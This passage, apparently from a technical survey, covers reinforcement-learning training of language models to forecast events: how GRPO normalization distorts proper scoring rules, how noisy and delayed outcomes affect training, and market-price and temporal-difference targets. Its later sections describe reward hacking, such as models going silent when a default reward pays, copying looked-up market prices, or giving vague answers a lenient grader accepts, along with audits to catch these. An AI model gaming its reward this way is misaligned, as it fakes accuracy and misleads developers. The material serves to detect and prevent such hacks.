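Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the bias. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it does not. For a report r, the average normalized advantage is about

p (S(r, 1) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)(S(r, 0) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε)

The true advantage is the same expression without the two divisors. (The approximation assumes a large group and ignores the dependence between a group's mean and its spread.)

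Dividing the reward by σ₁ when the event happens and by σ₀ when it doesn't makes a proper rule improper, because the scaling depends on the outcome. The effect is the same as giving events that happen σ₀/σ₁ times as much weight. In a large group split evenly between reports of 0.7 and 0.9, this ratio is 4, and the best report for a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.90.

At the start of training, if reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and normalization introduces no bias. The bias appears once reports concentrate on one side of 50%. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern in simulations with the Brier score, and they suspect it holds for strictly proper rules in general.

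The tangent construction from the section on scoring rules supports this. If the reports cluster closely around r, the reward changes with the report at a rate of (1 − r)G″(r) if the event happens and −rG″(r) if it does not. The ratio σ₀/σ₁ is therefore about r/(1 − r) for any smooth, strictly proper rule, as long as ε is negligible. Training then pushes the report toward odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the current report's odds.

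Suppose the model has already learned to report the correct probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. The target odds become 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target moves to 0.93. Unless the true probability is exactly one half, the target remains more extreme than the reports until they reach the end of the range, as they did in the synthetic experiment.

### Questions with several outcomes

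Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. Let q_k be the probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and σ_k the standard deviation of the score across rollouts if k happens. In the limit of a large group, normalized training aims for

q̃_k = [q_k/(σ_k + ε)] / Σ_j [q_j/(σ_j + ε)]

This equals the honest forecast only if all the σ_k are equal. Otherwise, it shifts weight toward outcomes for which the rollouts' scores would vary less.

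With two outcomes the distortion usually leads to overconfidence, but with more it can lead to underconfidence. Suppose candidates A, B and C have true chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. One rollout gives exactly those probabilities, and another gives 35%, 35% and 30%. On Brier's original scale, the flatter forecast scores 0.18 worse if A wins and 0.12 better if B or C wins. Without normalization its average advantage is −0.0075, so training favours the accurate forecast. With normalization its average advantage is +0.1, because A loses 55% of the time, so training makes the model underconfident about A.

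Ye and colleagues prove that the target is never flatter than the honest forecast if more likely outcomes always have smaller score spreads. Otherwise, the target may be sharper or flatter, or it may shift probability from one candidate to another. The proof assumes that rollouts have the same evidence. In their training, the model searched separately in each rollout on the same question and often read different articles, so the formula describes those runs only approximately.

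To test the effect, the team trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air with and without normalization for each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score. These models also trained on forecasts from several dates per event, which the next section covers. Each model then made 3,188 forecasts on later events, most of which had more than two possible outcomes.

| Reward | Normalization | Brier score (0 to 2) | Log score | Unreadable forecasts |
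|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with normalization made the forecasts worse. Unreadable answers, which received the worst possible score, accounted for about half of the Brier difference in the first pair of runs but none of it in the second. Among forecasts that were readable in both runs of a pair, the models trained without normalization still scored significantly better.

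Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair. Most of the damage was to calibration, and in these runs it took the form of overconfidence. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs, so the size of the effect could differ if the team repeated the training. Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues had also dropped normalization from their forecasting work. (A later section describes the extreme forecasts that Turtel and colleagues encountered.)

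### What normalization is for

GRPO became popular for mathematics problems, where the right answer is fixed. A given set of rollouts therefore always has the same divisor, so normalization changes how much each question counts without biasing the reward toward one outcome. It gives more weight to questions on which the rollouts earn similar rewards.

That is a disadvantage when the small differences between rewards are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing normalization improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward was a noisy score from a model of human preferences. With sparse, noise-free rewards, normalization made little difference. Forecasting rewards resemble the noisy case. If all the rollouts on a question report between 0.60 and 0.62, which end of that range scores higher is mostly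 luck, yet normalization makes the update as large as for reports between 0.1 and 0.9.

When the reward has several parts, removing normalization can keep a model from learning one of them. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the required format. The model used the right format 76% of the time after standard GRPO training, but 0% of the time after training without normalization, below the untrained model's 5%. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues combined a forecasting score with format penalties and had no such problem. Only 3 forecasts from one of their unnormalized runs and 13 from the other were unreadable. The two results suggest that developers who drop normalization should check the format separately.

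To control only the size of the updates, a developer can divide all the rewards by one number fixed in advance. This scales the gain and the loss from an exaggerated report by the same factor, so the best report stays the same.

### Group size

If the code only subtracts the mean, any group of two or more rollouts preserves the best report. Larger groups make the comparison less noisy. Bereket and Leskovec used 4 rollouts per question in the CRISPR experiment, Ye and colleagues used 16, and the Thinking Machines recipe uses 32. Adding rollouts does not remove the distortion caused by normalization, since the formula for the distorted target describes very large groups.

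The argument for subtracting the mean assumes that a rollout's reward depends only on its own report and the outcome. The average of several forecasts is often more accurate than a single forecast, so a designer might break this assumption to improve the average. But if every rollout in the group receives the score of the group's average forecast, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

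GRPO also underweights a bonus for responses that differ from others in their group. Gao and colleagues show that if the bonus depends on the average difference between pairs of responses, GRPO applies none of its intended weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. To correct this, they credit each response with the change it makes to the whole group's reward.

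### Clipping the update

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of rollouts to save computing time. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the text. The code therefore multiplies each advantage A by ρ, the ratio of the text's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a limit δ. The quantity to maximize is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A)

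where "clip" moves ρ to the nearest value in the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ. (This is separate from clipping the reported probability, which changes the scoring rule.)

If the code makes only one update per batch, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. With more updates, clipping can bias the result. Bereket and Leskovec tested this on their synthetic data with ten updates per batch and limits of 0.2 and 0.001, the second of which causes frequent clipping. For GRPO without normalization, the ECE rose only from 0.002 to 0.005 under either limit. With normalization, it was 0.239 in every case. Clipping therefore did little harm in this experiment, but the proofs about subtracting the mean do not cover it.

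### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Many training runs subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty helps to keep the text readable, but it changes the optimum. With a coefficient of β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

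π_start(o) × exp(expected reward of o / β)

Under the Brier score, the expected reward for reporting r when the true probability is p is −(r − p)² plus a constant. If the starting model spreads its reports evenly, the best policy's reports vary around p with a standard deviation of about √(β/2), which is 0.02 for β = 0.001 and 0.05 for β = 0.005.

A biased starting model pulls the reports toward its bias. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, but the starting model's reports follow a bell curve centered on 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the penalty applies only to the reported number, the average report under the best policy is 0.71 with a penalty weight of β = 0.001, 0.74 with β = 0.005 and about 0.85 with β = 0.1.

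Bereket and Leskovec used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 in the CRISPR experiment and still got well-calibrated forecasts from three of the four methods, though they did not test the penalty separately. Ye and colleagues set the coefficient to zero for their own model. Chat models often start out overconfident, so a large coefficient would preserve some of the overconfidence that training is meant to remove.

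## Dealing with noisy and late outcomes

Outcomes depend partly on luck, so even an unbiased update moves the model in the wrong direction on many individual questions. This noise averages out over enough questions, but the supply of questions is limited and some outcomes take months to arrive. Developers can train on a target that is less noisy than the raw outcome or available sooner, but most of these substitutes introduce new errors.

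### How many outcomes it takes to notice an error

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and compare reports of 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, the report of 0.8 has the better Brier score by 0.05. If it does not, the report of 0.7 is better by 0.15. The honest report of 0.7 is therefore better by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01 on average. The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is 0.09, about nine times the average difference.

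Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.09/√n. It takes about 340 questions for the expected advantage of 0.01 to equal two standard errors. For a true probability p and a report that is off by δ, the number is

n = 16 p(1 − p)/δ²

Detecting an error of 5 percentage points takes about 1,340 questions, and an error of 2 points takes 8,400. Even with this many questions, the measured advantage will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The first comparison would need about 680 questions to reach two standard errors in 80% of attempts.

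A single training step uses far fewer questions, with only 16 in the Thinking Machines recipe. If each had a true probability of 0.7, reporting 0.8 would get a better total score than reporting 0.7 in 25% of steps and tie in another 20%. Sampling more rollouts per question doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

Training can still work with noisy outcomes because small updates accumulate over many steps, and what a model learns from one football match also applies to the next. Training is harder for events with few close parallels, so Lee and colleagues treat noise and the scarcity of similar events as one problem.

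Levy measured how much noisy outcomes hurt training in a setting where he knew the true probabilities. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small model on them in two ways. One reward measured how close the model came to the answer. The other treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise, and measured how close the model came to the draw. After 512 examples, the model trained on the answers got about 75% of the problems right, and the models trained on random draws averaged about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the right format got about 67.5%, so the models trained on random draws learned nothing useful from them, and the draws may have done harm.

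Noise may not explain the whole difference, because Levy's training also used standard-deviation normalization, which distorts the best report when outcomes are random but not when the target is fixed.

### Replacing the outcome with a frequency

Some situations recur often enough that a developer can estimate the probability of each outcome from past cases. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the winner of an American football game from the state of play. Rewarding the model based on each game's result made its calibration worse. They then replaced the result with the share of past cases in which a team in a similar state of play won.

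Suppose teams in a given state won 280 of 400 past games. The target is then 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.02. Against this target, a report of 0.7 scores 0.01 better than a report of 0.8 every time, not just on average.

The disadvantage is that the target ignores everything the developer left out of the definition of a similar state. If the quarterback has just been injured and the team's real chance of winning is 0.5, the model still gets the highest reward for reporting 0.7, so it learns to ignore the injury. Adding injuries to the definition leaves fewer matching games, and with only 25 matches the standard error rises to 0.09.

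One compromise is to pull the estimate for a rare situation toward the average of a broader category. The cricket model in *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) estimates the outcome of the next ball from the required scoring rate, wickets in hand and phase of the innings. When it has little data for a combination of these, it relies more on the average for the same phase and number of wickets. This reduces noise but blurs real differences between situations.

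When the football model gave its forecast without reasoning, it was as well calibrated as the betting market. It was better calibrated than a leading general model with no special training, but the two had the same Brier score, so the general model must have been slightly better at telling likely wins from unlikely ones. A simple table-based estimate also had the same Brier score, so the trained model was no more accurate than the kind of statistics that supplied its target. The market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the other forecasters lacked.

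### Keeping the update away from the reasoning

Singh and colleagues also found that when the model reasoned before answering, optimizing the final probability made its reasoning incoherent. The update treats all the text in a rollout alike, so a muddled argument becomes more likely if it happens to precede a high-scoring probability.

The researchers tried two solutions. One was to have the model predict directly, without writing any reasoning. The other was to apply a gradient mask, which removes the reasoning from the update so that only the final forecast is directly reinforced. The masked model still wrote arguments, and its forecast followed from them.

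The mask also prevents the reward from teaching the model to reason better, which was the purpose of reinforcement learning in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al.). The football model needed little reasoning because a few facts about the state of play contain most of the relevant information. A question about a parliamentary vote requires the model to find and weigh evidence, so a mask would limit it much more.

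### Market prices as targets

For an open question, a prediction market provides a probability immediately. Levy trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, each with a short summary of relevant news. In his main experiment, the reward for a report r when the market price was m was

m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r)

with a floor of −5. For ordinary prices, this is highest when r equals m.

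A market price can be a much less noisy target than an outcome. Suppose market prices for events with a 70% chance vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Replacing the outcome with the price reduces the variance of the target from 0.21 to 0.0025. Detecting the difference between reports of 0.7 and 0.8 then takes about 4 questions instead of 340.

Levy's rewards measure agreement with the market, not accuracy about events. His smallest model's average reward rose from −1.66 to −0.42 during training. His 3- and 7-billion-parameter models both started near −1 and ended at −0.31 and −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, got −0.62 from the same summaries. Levy attributes his models' similar final scores to the limited information in the summaries. The scores may also have levelled off partly because the reward has a maximum, since even an exact copy of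 a market price of 0.9 gets −0.33.

A model that copied every market price exactly would only match the market's Brier score. A model trained on prices can average out random errors in individual prices, but it will learn any systematic error, such as a tendency to overprice unlikely events. This limit matters little while models are much less accurate than the market, as they were in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, but it matters more for a developer who wants to beat the market or forecast well on questions that nobody trades.

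If the model can search the web, it may also learn to look up the price instead of forecasting. Levy checked his 1,024 summaries and found one that contained the exact price and seven with figures close to it, too few to explain his main result. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) rewards a searching model based on outcomes and hides the market-price tools during training. *FutureWorld* does not exclude prediction markets or betting-odds sites, and leaves open how this affects what the model learns.

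### Several forecast dates for one outcome

An event has only one outcome, but a model can forecast it on many dates. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 resolved Polymarket events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, or about four dates per event, between August 2025 and February 2026. On each date, the open model GLM-4.5-Air could search and read news published by then and run its own code before reporting a probability for every possible outcome. Each forecast received its own Brier reward, which was compared only with the rewards of other rollouts for the same event and date.

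This design keeps the scoring rule proper, because the honest report on each date still earns the highest score on average. However, all four dates share one outcome. If the probability is 0.7 on every date, a model that always reports 0.8 will score better than an honest model on all four dates if the event happens and worse on all four if it doesn't, so averaging the four scores does not reduce the noise. The extra dates give the model practice with different amounts of evidence, but they also bring back some of the danger of repeating questions, since the model trains on the same outcome about four times in each pass through the data.

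The table shows results on two sets of later questions. Forecast-Dojo had 230 events with 797 dated forecasts, and FutureX had 343 events. Brier scores use the original scale from 0 to 2.

| Training | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| One date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |
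| Several dates, with a notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 | 0.545 |

On Forecast-Dojo, training on one date per event produced about 60% of the improvement in the Brier score, and adding more dates produced the rest. The additional dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event's end but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

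The single-date run used the same 1,028 events, so the comparison shows only that adding dates for those events helps. Training on 3,965 separate events might work as well or better, if a developer could get them.

The notebook let the model carry notes from one date to the next, but it did not improve the forecasts. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each date has its own reward, so the model isn't rewarded for writing a note that improves a later forecast.

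### Separating missing evidence from bad reporting

The model's expected loss relative to an ideal forecaster is the sum of an evidence gap and a reporting gap (see the opening section). Suppose the model missed an article that would have changed the correct forecast to 0.8 in half of similar cases and to 0.4 in the other half. Without the article, the best report is 0.6, but the model reports 0.7.

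With the yes/no Brier score, missing the article adds 0.04 to the average loss, because 0.6 is always 0.2 away from the better-informed forecast (0.8 or 0.4). Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 adds another 0.01. The total of 0.05 equals the average of (0.8 − 0.7)² and (0.4 − 0.7)². The two losses add up to the total only on average, not in each case.

Nobody knows these ideal forecasts for real events, so Ye and colleagues tested the two skills by swapping evidence between models. They saved the articles found by the untrained model and by the trained one, then gave each set to several models that could not search. The table shows the Brier scores of the resulting forecasts.

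| Model making the forecast | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model forecast better with the articles that the trained model had found, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Training therefore improved both finding articles and reporting probabilities, but it improved reporting much more. More than half of the reporting gain also appeared when the models had no articles, so part of it probably came from better default probabilities.

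Training a model on articles already collected for it can make it search less. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForesight team's method, then let it search for itself. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before this training. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo.

### Using the next forecast as the target

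A forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather every day doesn't have to wait until Saturday to learn something. If the forecast rises from 50% on Monday to 75% on Tuesday, then Monday's was probably too low. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, developed this idea into a family of training methods. Ordinary outcome-based training changes the weights in proportion to

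(outcome − forecast) × ∇ forecast

The simplest temporal-difference method, TD(0), trains each forecast to match the next one, except for the last forecast before the event, which it trains to match the outcome.

Suppose a model forecasts the chance of rain on Saturday as 0.5 on Wednesday, 0.7 on Thursday and 0.6 on Friday, and Saturday is dry. The table shows the error each method is designed to correct.

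| Forecast | Outcome as target | Next forecast as target, TD(0) | Mixture, TD(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Thursday, 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Friday, 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

For Wednesday, the later changes are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.6, which add up to the full error of −0.5. Sutton's general method, TD(λ), multiplies each successive change by another factor of λ. With λ = 0.5, the error for Wednesday is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0. Setting λ to 1 gives the same total update as using the outcome, but the code can compute it as new forecasts arrive.

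The next forecast is usually less noisy than the outcome. If the chance of rain is 0.5 on Wednesday and will move to either 0.3 or 0.7 on Thursday with equal probability, Thursday's forecast has a variance of 0.04, while the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Sutton argued that temporal-difference methods, which train each forecast toward the next one, learn faster and predict more accurately on most real multi-step problems, and he proved that they converge in special cases.

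The method relies on the later forecasts being right on average. Correct forecasts have this property because today's probability equals the average of the probabilities that could follow tomorrow. The cricket model has it because it computes each win probability as a weighted average over the possible results of the next ball. A language model isn't guaranteed to have it. If its Thursday forecasts are overconfident, TD(0) makes its Wednesday forecasts overconfident too. If a model always reports 0.5, TD(0) doesn't correct its Wednesday or Thursday forecasts until the outcomes have changed its Friday forecasts. Setting λ between 0 and 1 limits both problems by giving the outcome some direct influence.

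*Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) adapts the method to classifiers that update their prediction as more of a sequence arrives. The probabilities from the next prediction are the target for the earlier one, and the loss is logarithmic instead of Sutton's squared error. A designer could apply the same idea to written forecasts by rewarding a report r with −(r − P)², where P is the model's forecast from a later date. The code should treat P as fixed, because if the later forecast also earned a reward for matching the earlier one, a model could get the maximum reward by giving the same forecast every time.

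The later forecast can also come from a market. Lee and colleagues discuss labelling an earlier question with a later market price. This price reflects some of the news from between the two dates and is available before the event resolves, but it also contains the market's errors.

Another early reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the model's work. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) divides the model's research into segments and rewards each one separately. One criterion penalizes changes in probability that the evidence does not support. The rubric gives feedback on particular steps, but it can reward work that meets the criteria even when the forecast is inaccurate. On 126 simulated market questions, the trained model's accuracy at confidences of 0.7 and above was close to the market's, but the sample is too small to detect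 small differences.

### Rewarding consistency between forecasts

Some errors are visible without any outcome. If a model gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that the same candidate will not, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Lee and colleagues report that language models often make such mistakes, and they describe a test set with ten consistency rules. A designer could use these rules for training on questions that have not resolved, for example with the reward

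−(P(A) + P(not A) − 1)²

The difficulty is that forecasts can be consistent and still contain no information. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes several natural checks.

| Check | Requirement | Always answering 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for the same question in other words | Passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | Passes |
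| Three rival candidates | Probabilities add up to 1 | Fails with 1.5 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | Fails with 0.5 against 0.25 |

Harder checks rule out the constant 0.5, but not every uninformative answer. For example, a model could give each of the three candidates a 1/3 chance without reading anything about them. Levy also notes that consistency tests can be gamed.

Combining the consistency reward with an outcome-based score greatly reduces this problem. Suppose A has a true chance of 0.8, and the model reports 0.9 for A and 0.3 for "not A". These errors add 0.02 to its expected Brier loss, and the consistency penalty is 0.04. Reporting 0.5 for both avoids the penalty but adds 0.18 to the Brier loss. The uninformative answers score better when consistency is the only reward, but with the Brier score included, they do so only if the consistency penalty is weighted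 more than four times as heavily as the Brier loss.

When forecasts are based on the same evidence, honest probabilities satisfy all these rules, so a consistency penalty doesn't change the best report. But if the model searches separately for each question, it may find different articles and have good reason to give forecasts that break the rules. The penalty would then pull each forecast away from what its articles support.

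### Waiting for events or replaying the past

Developers can train on real outcomes by delaying the weight update until the events resolve. *FutureWorld* does this in a daily cycle. At 20:00, the model searches the web and forecasts up to 500 events that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. Its searches cannot reveal the outcomes because the events have not happened yet. The system stores the rollouts, looks up the outcomes at 20:30 the following evening, calculates the rewards and updates the weights.

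The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, so later gains could not come from easier questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. Because the models could read betting odds, some of this improvement may come from better use of other people's forecasts.

Even with a one-day horizon, about 36% of questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, so the system discarded them. At that rate, 500 questions yield about 320 outcomes a day, slightly too few to distinguish a report of 0.7 from one of 0.8. Discarding questions can also bias training if one answer takes longer to confirm than the other. Suppose half of all events happen, and the system confirms 80% of YES outcomes on time but only 50% of NO outcomes. About 62% of the remaining questions will then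 be YES, and the model will learn to report probabilities that are too high. Checking again on later days would reduce this bias and recover some of the lost outcomes.

Delay also means the model has changed by the time its rewards arrive. On *FutureWorld*'s schedule, the model makes Tuesday's forecasts half an hour before Monday's outcomes arrive, so it goes through one update before receiving the rewards for Tuesday's forecasts. With daily updates and a month's delay, there would be about 30 updates. The code can correct for the change by comparing each rollout's probability under the old and new versions of the model, but the correction becomes less reliable the more the two versions differ.

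Replaying past events avoids the wait for outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) includes a question about whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model sees only news published by 15 January, and a separate system settles the question from later news. A live system would wait up to six weeks for this reward, while a replay provides it immediately. Developers can also replay the same questions with different rewards, which makes comparisons such as AlphaBet's possible. The main risk is leakage, in which the model has access to information from after the cutoff date.

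Live training suits questions that resolve quickly, but a developer who used it alone would have few outcomes for training a model to predict events months away. Replay can cover those longer horizons, and the developer can then use live questions to check that the improvement didn't come from leakage. If people act on the live forecasts, though, the forecasts may change the events they predict, a problem that a later section covers.

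## Finding and closing other forms of reward hacking

Policy-gradient training reinforces whatever the reward code scores highly, and the code measures very little of what the developer cares about. For a yes/no forecast, it uses a number and an outcome. For a free-form answer, it also uses a grade from another model, and many training runs add scores for the format or quality of the text. A developer can find many hacks before training by checking these inputs one at a time.

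### Auditing the reward code

The developer first lists every value the code reads, including the defaults it uses when something is missing, and asks how a response could get a good value for each without any forecasting. The developer then chooses a statistic that would change if the model started doing this, and logs it during training. The average reward won't work for this because it rises whether the model forecasts better or cheats. The last step is to fix the reward.

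| Input | How to satisfy it without forecasting | Sign to watch for | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward for an unreadable forecast | Give no number | More unreadable responses | Set the default to the worst possible reward |
| Grade for a free-form answer | Give a vague answer, or several at once | Two graders disagree more often | Grade more strictly |
| Prompt and search results | Copy or look up the answer | Scores far better than the market's | Filter the material |
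| Judge's score for the reasoning | Write what the judge favours | Reasoning scores rise but forecasts don't improve | Check the judge against outcomes |
| Question, if the model chooses it | Pick events that are nearly certain | Most chosen events are nearly certain | Assign questions, or subtract a benchmark's score |

The same audit applied to a stated confidence would turn up the deliberately wrong answers that Damani and colleagues studied.

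### Telling hacking from a faulty update

A bad habit that spreads during training is reward hacking only if it increases the expected reward. Suppose a model starts to report 0 for events that have a 3% chance of happening. Under the Brier score, reporting 0 has an expected loss of 0.0300, while honestly reporting 3% has an expected loss of 0.0291. Because the honest report scores slightly better, the habit must have another cause, perhaps chance outcomes or dividing advantages by their standard deviation, and changing the scoring rule would not help. But if the code gave a reward of 0 for making no forecast, the model would get a higher reward on average by staying silent, and the developer would have to change the reward.

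For large effects, a developer can compare the average raw reward of stored rollouts that show the habit with that of other rollouts on the same questions. For small effects, the developer needs a calculation like the one above. A report of 0 beats the honest report in 97% of these cases, so a modest sample could easily give the wrong answer about which earns more on average.

Some model behaviors neither gain nor lose reward. For example, if the code scores only the final number, the reward does not keep the model's reasoning readable, and updates based on lucky outcomes can slowly change that reasoning.

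### Extreme forecasts and garbled reasoning

Turtel and colleagues (2025) encountered several of these problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They trained it on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, using the negative Brier score as the reward. Each question came with news headlines published before a randomly chosen forecast date.

They compared four algorithms. Two were versions of GRPO, one with standard-deviation normalization and one without, both using four rollouts per question. ReMax subtracts a learned baseline from each reward and does not normalize. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse responses. In a second set of experiments, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

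Standard GRPO without guardrails produced a model that sometimes reported exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Macron, it reasoned that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and forecast 0.000. On another question it wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". Of its forecasts, 39.3% were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range. Without normalization the share was 7.9%, as expected from the bias described earlier.

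Extreme forecasts can be reasonable because many market questions have one very likely answer, and 7.9% could even be too few. The forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 are better evidence of a fault, because the model's own reasoning was less certain than that.

The model trained without normalization had a different problem. It switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence in a response about whether the American football player Patrick Mahomes would reach a certain rushing total in the Super Bowl, and other responses contained broken phrases. These errors did not increase the reward, so they were probably a side effect of the updates.

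Two other training settings may have contributed. The KL penalty kept the model close to a reference model, but the team regularly reset that reference to the current version, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the text to its original style. The team also gave a small bonus for entropy, or variety in the model's choice of tokens, and random text easily scores well on this measure. The study did not test either setting separately.

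### The guardrails

To stabilize training on the larger dataset, Turtel and colleagues added an automatic check that estimated how much of each response was gibberish or out-of-context non-English text, and penalized the response in proportion to each. A response with no explanation in its reasoning section lost a fixed amount, and a good explanation could earn a bonus. The team also limited response length and set a criterion for stopping training early.

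With these guardrails and the larger dataset, 13.1% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and fewer were close to 0 than before. Gibberish became less common, though some broken sentences remained. The team changed the amount of data at the same time, so the guardrails' contribution is unclear. None of the text checks applies to the forecast itself, so they probably didn't directly cause the change in extreme forecasts.

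The check also cut off its input at 16,000 characters. In an audit, a developer should find out whether a response can exceed such a limit, since the check would not penalize any gibberish after that point.

### What an unreadable answer should cost

A model sometimes runs out of space, omits its probability, or writes it in a form the code can't read. The code still has to assign a reward, and the right default depends on the scale. A reward of 0 is the worst possible under one minus the Brier score but the best possible under the negative Brier score, where a default of 0 would reward the model for failing to give a readable probability.

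Turtel and colleagues give unreadable forecasts a reward of −1 in training, but they also write that any formatting error in the text check "zeroes the reward". The paper doesn't make clear whether this zero applies to the whole reward or only to the text-quality part. If it applies to the whole reward, a malformed response would earn as much as a perfect forecast. Anyone reusing the design should test for this by passing an empty response through the code.

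A forecast of r for an event with true probability p receives an average reward of −(r − p)² − p(1 − p). A model does better by not forecasting when the reward for giving no forecast is higher than this.

| Reward for silence (negative Brier scale) | When silence pays on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | For any uncertain event |
| −0.25 | When the model is badly overconfident, such as reporting 0.95 for a 70% chance |
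| −0.45 | When the model claims certainty about coin flips |
| −1 | Never |

If failing to answer earns a default score of −0.25, an overconfident model can improve its reward by not answering. The default equals the score of a 50% forecast, and an honest forecaster never does worse than that on average, but the report of 0.95 in the table earns −0.27. The model could also improve its reward by learning to report 0.7, but failing to answer may be easier to learn. Turtel and colleagues use the equivalent loss of 0.25 only when they evaluate models, so it can't affect the weights.

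*Do Your Own Research* uses the value in the third row. Its forecasting agent earns one minus the Brier score for a submitted forecast and 0.55 for submitting nothing. The model submitted forecasts on 79% of questions before training and about 100% after. A mild penalty can therefore be enough when most forecasts are better than the default.

A reward of −1 for an unreadable response can dominate the update. Suppose an event happens, three rollouts gave it probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and a fourth is unreadable. The average reward is −0.375, so the advantages are +0.285, +0.215, +0.125 and −0.625. All three forecasts become more likely, including the worst, and most of the update teaches the model to produce a number. This effect shrinks as unreadable responses become rare.

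*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* subtracts an extra point from the reward when the code can't extract the answer or the probability. Even if the forecast score defaulted to 0, the total would be −1, no better than the score of the worst readable response.

### Errors in grading free-form answers

A model also has to judge whether "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same answer. In that project, a small model, Qwen3-4B, did this during training and was told to match strictly but allow common aliases. A different model, Llama-4-Scout, graded the evaluations. The researchers checked both graders on answers to 207 questions, which the model being trained gave before and after training. The two graders agreed with each other about 97% of the time, and the researchers agreed with them more than 95% of the time.

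Random grading errors mainly distort the model's stated confidence. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones. An answer with a 10% chance of being right then has a 14% chance of passing, so the reward trains the model to state 14%. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, the reward trains it to state 86%.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause them. Suppose the grader accepts a vague answer such as "a senior government official" 30% of the time, although it is never specific enough to be right. Under the project's reward, which adds correctness to the Brier-based score, the vague answer with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.39 on average, while a specific name with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.24. A 5% error rate at the start of training doesn't prevent this, because vague answers may be rare at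 first and become common later.

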